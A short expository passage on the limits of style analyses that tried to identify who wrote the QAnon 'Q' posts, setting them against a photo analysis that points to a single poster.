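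The book was also about Q, and someone who spends years reading and discussing Q's posts may start to write like Q. The researchers searched for sentences that the candidates had copied from one another and tried to remove quotations of Q's posts. They could not remove habits that a candidate had picked up from Q, so a candidate's style could match Q's even if the candidate was not Q.

Two earlier style analyses also suggested that Q's posts had two writers. One of these analyses used three-character sequences too, so it could share some of the same weaknesses. An analysis of Q's photographs pointed to a single person, because most of them came from one time zone in Asia and the original pictures came from one camera throughout. The findings may be compatible, since the person who posted the photographs may not have written all the text.
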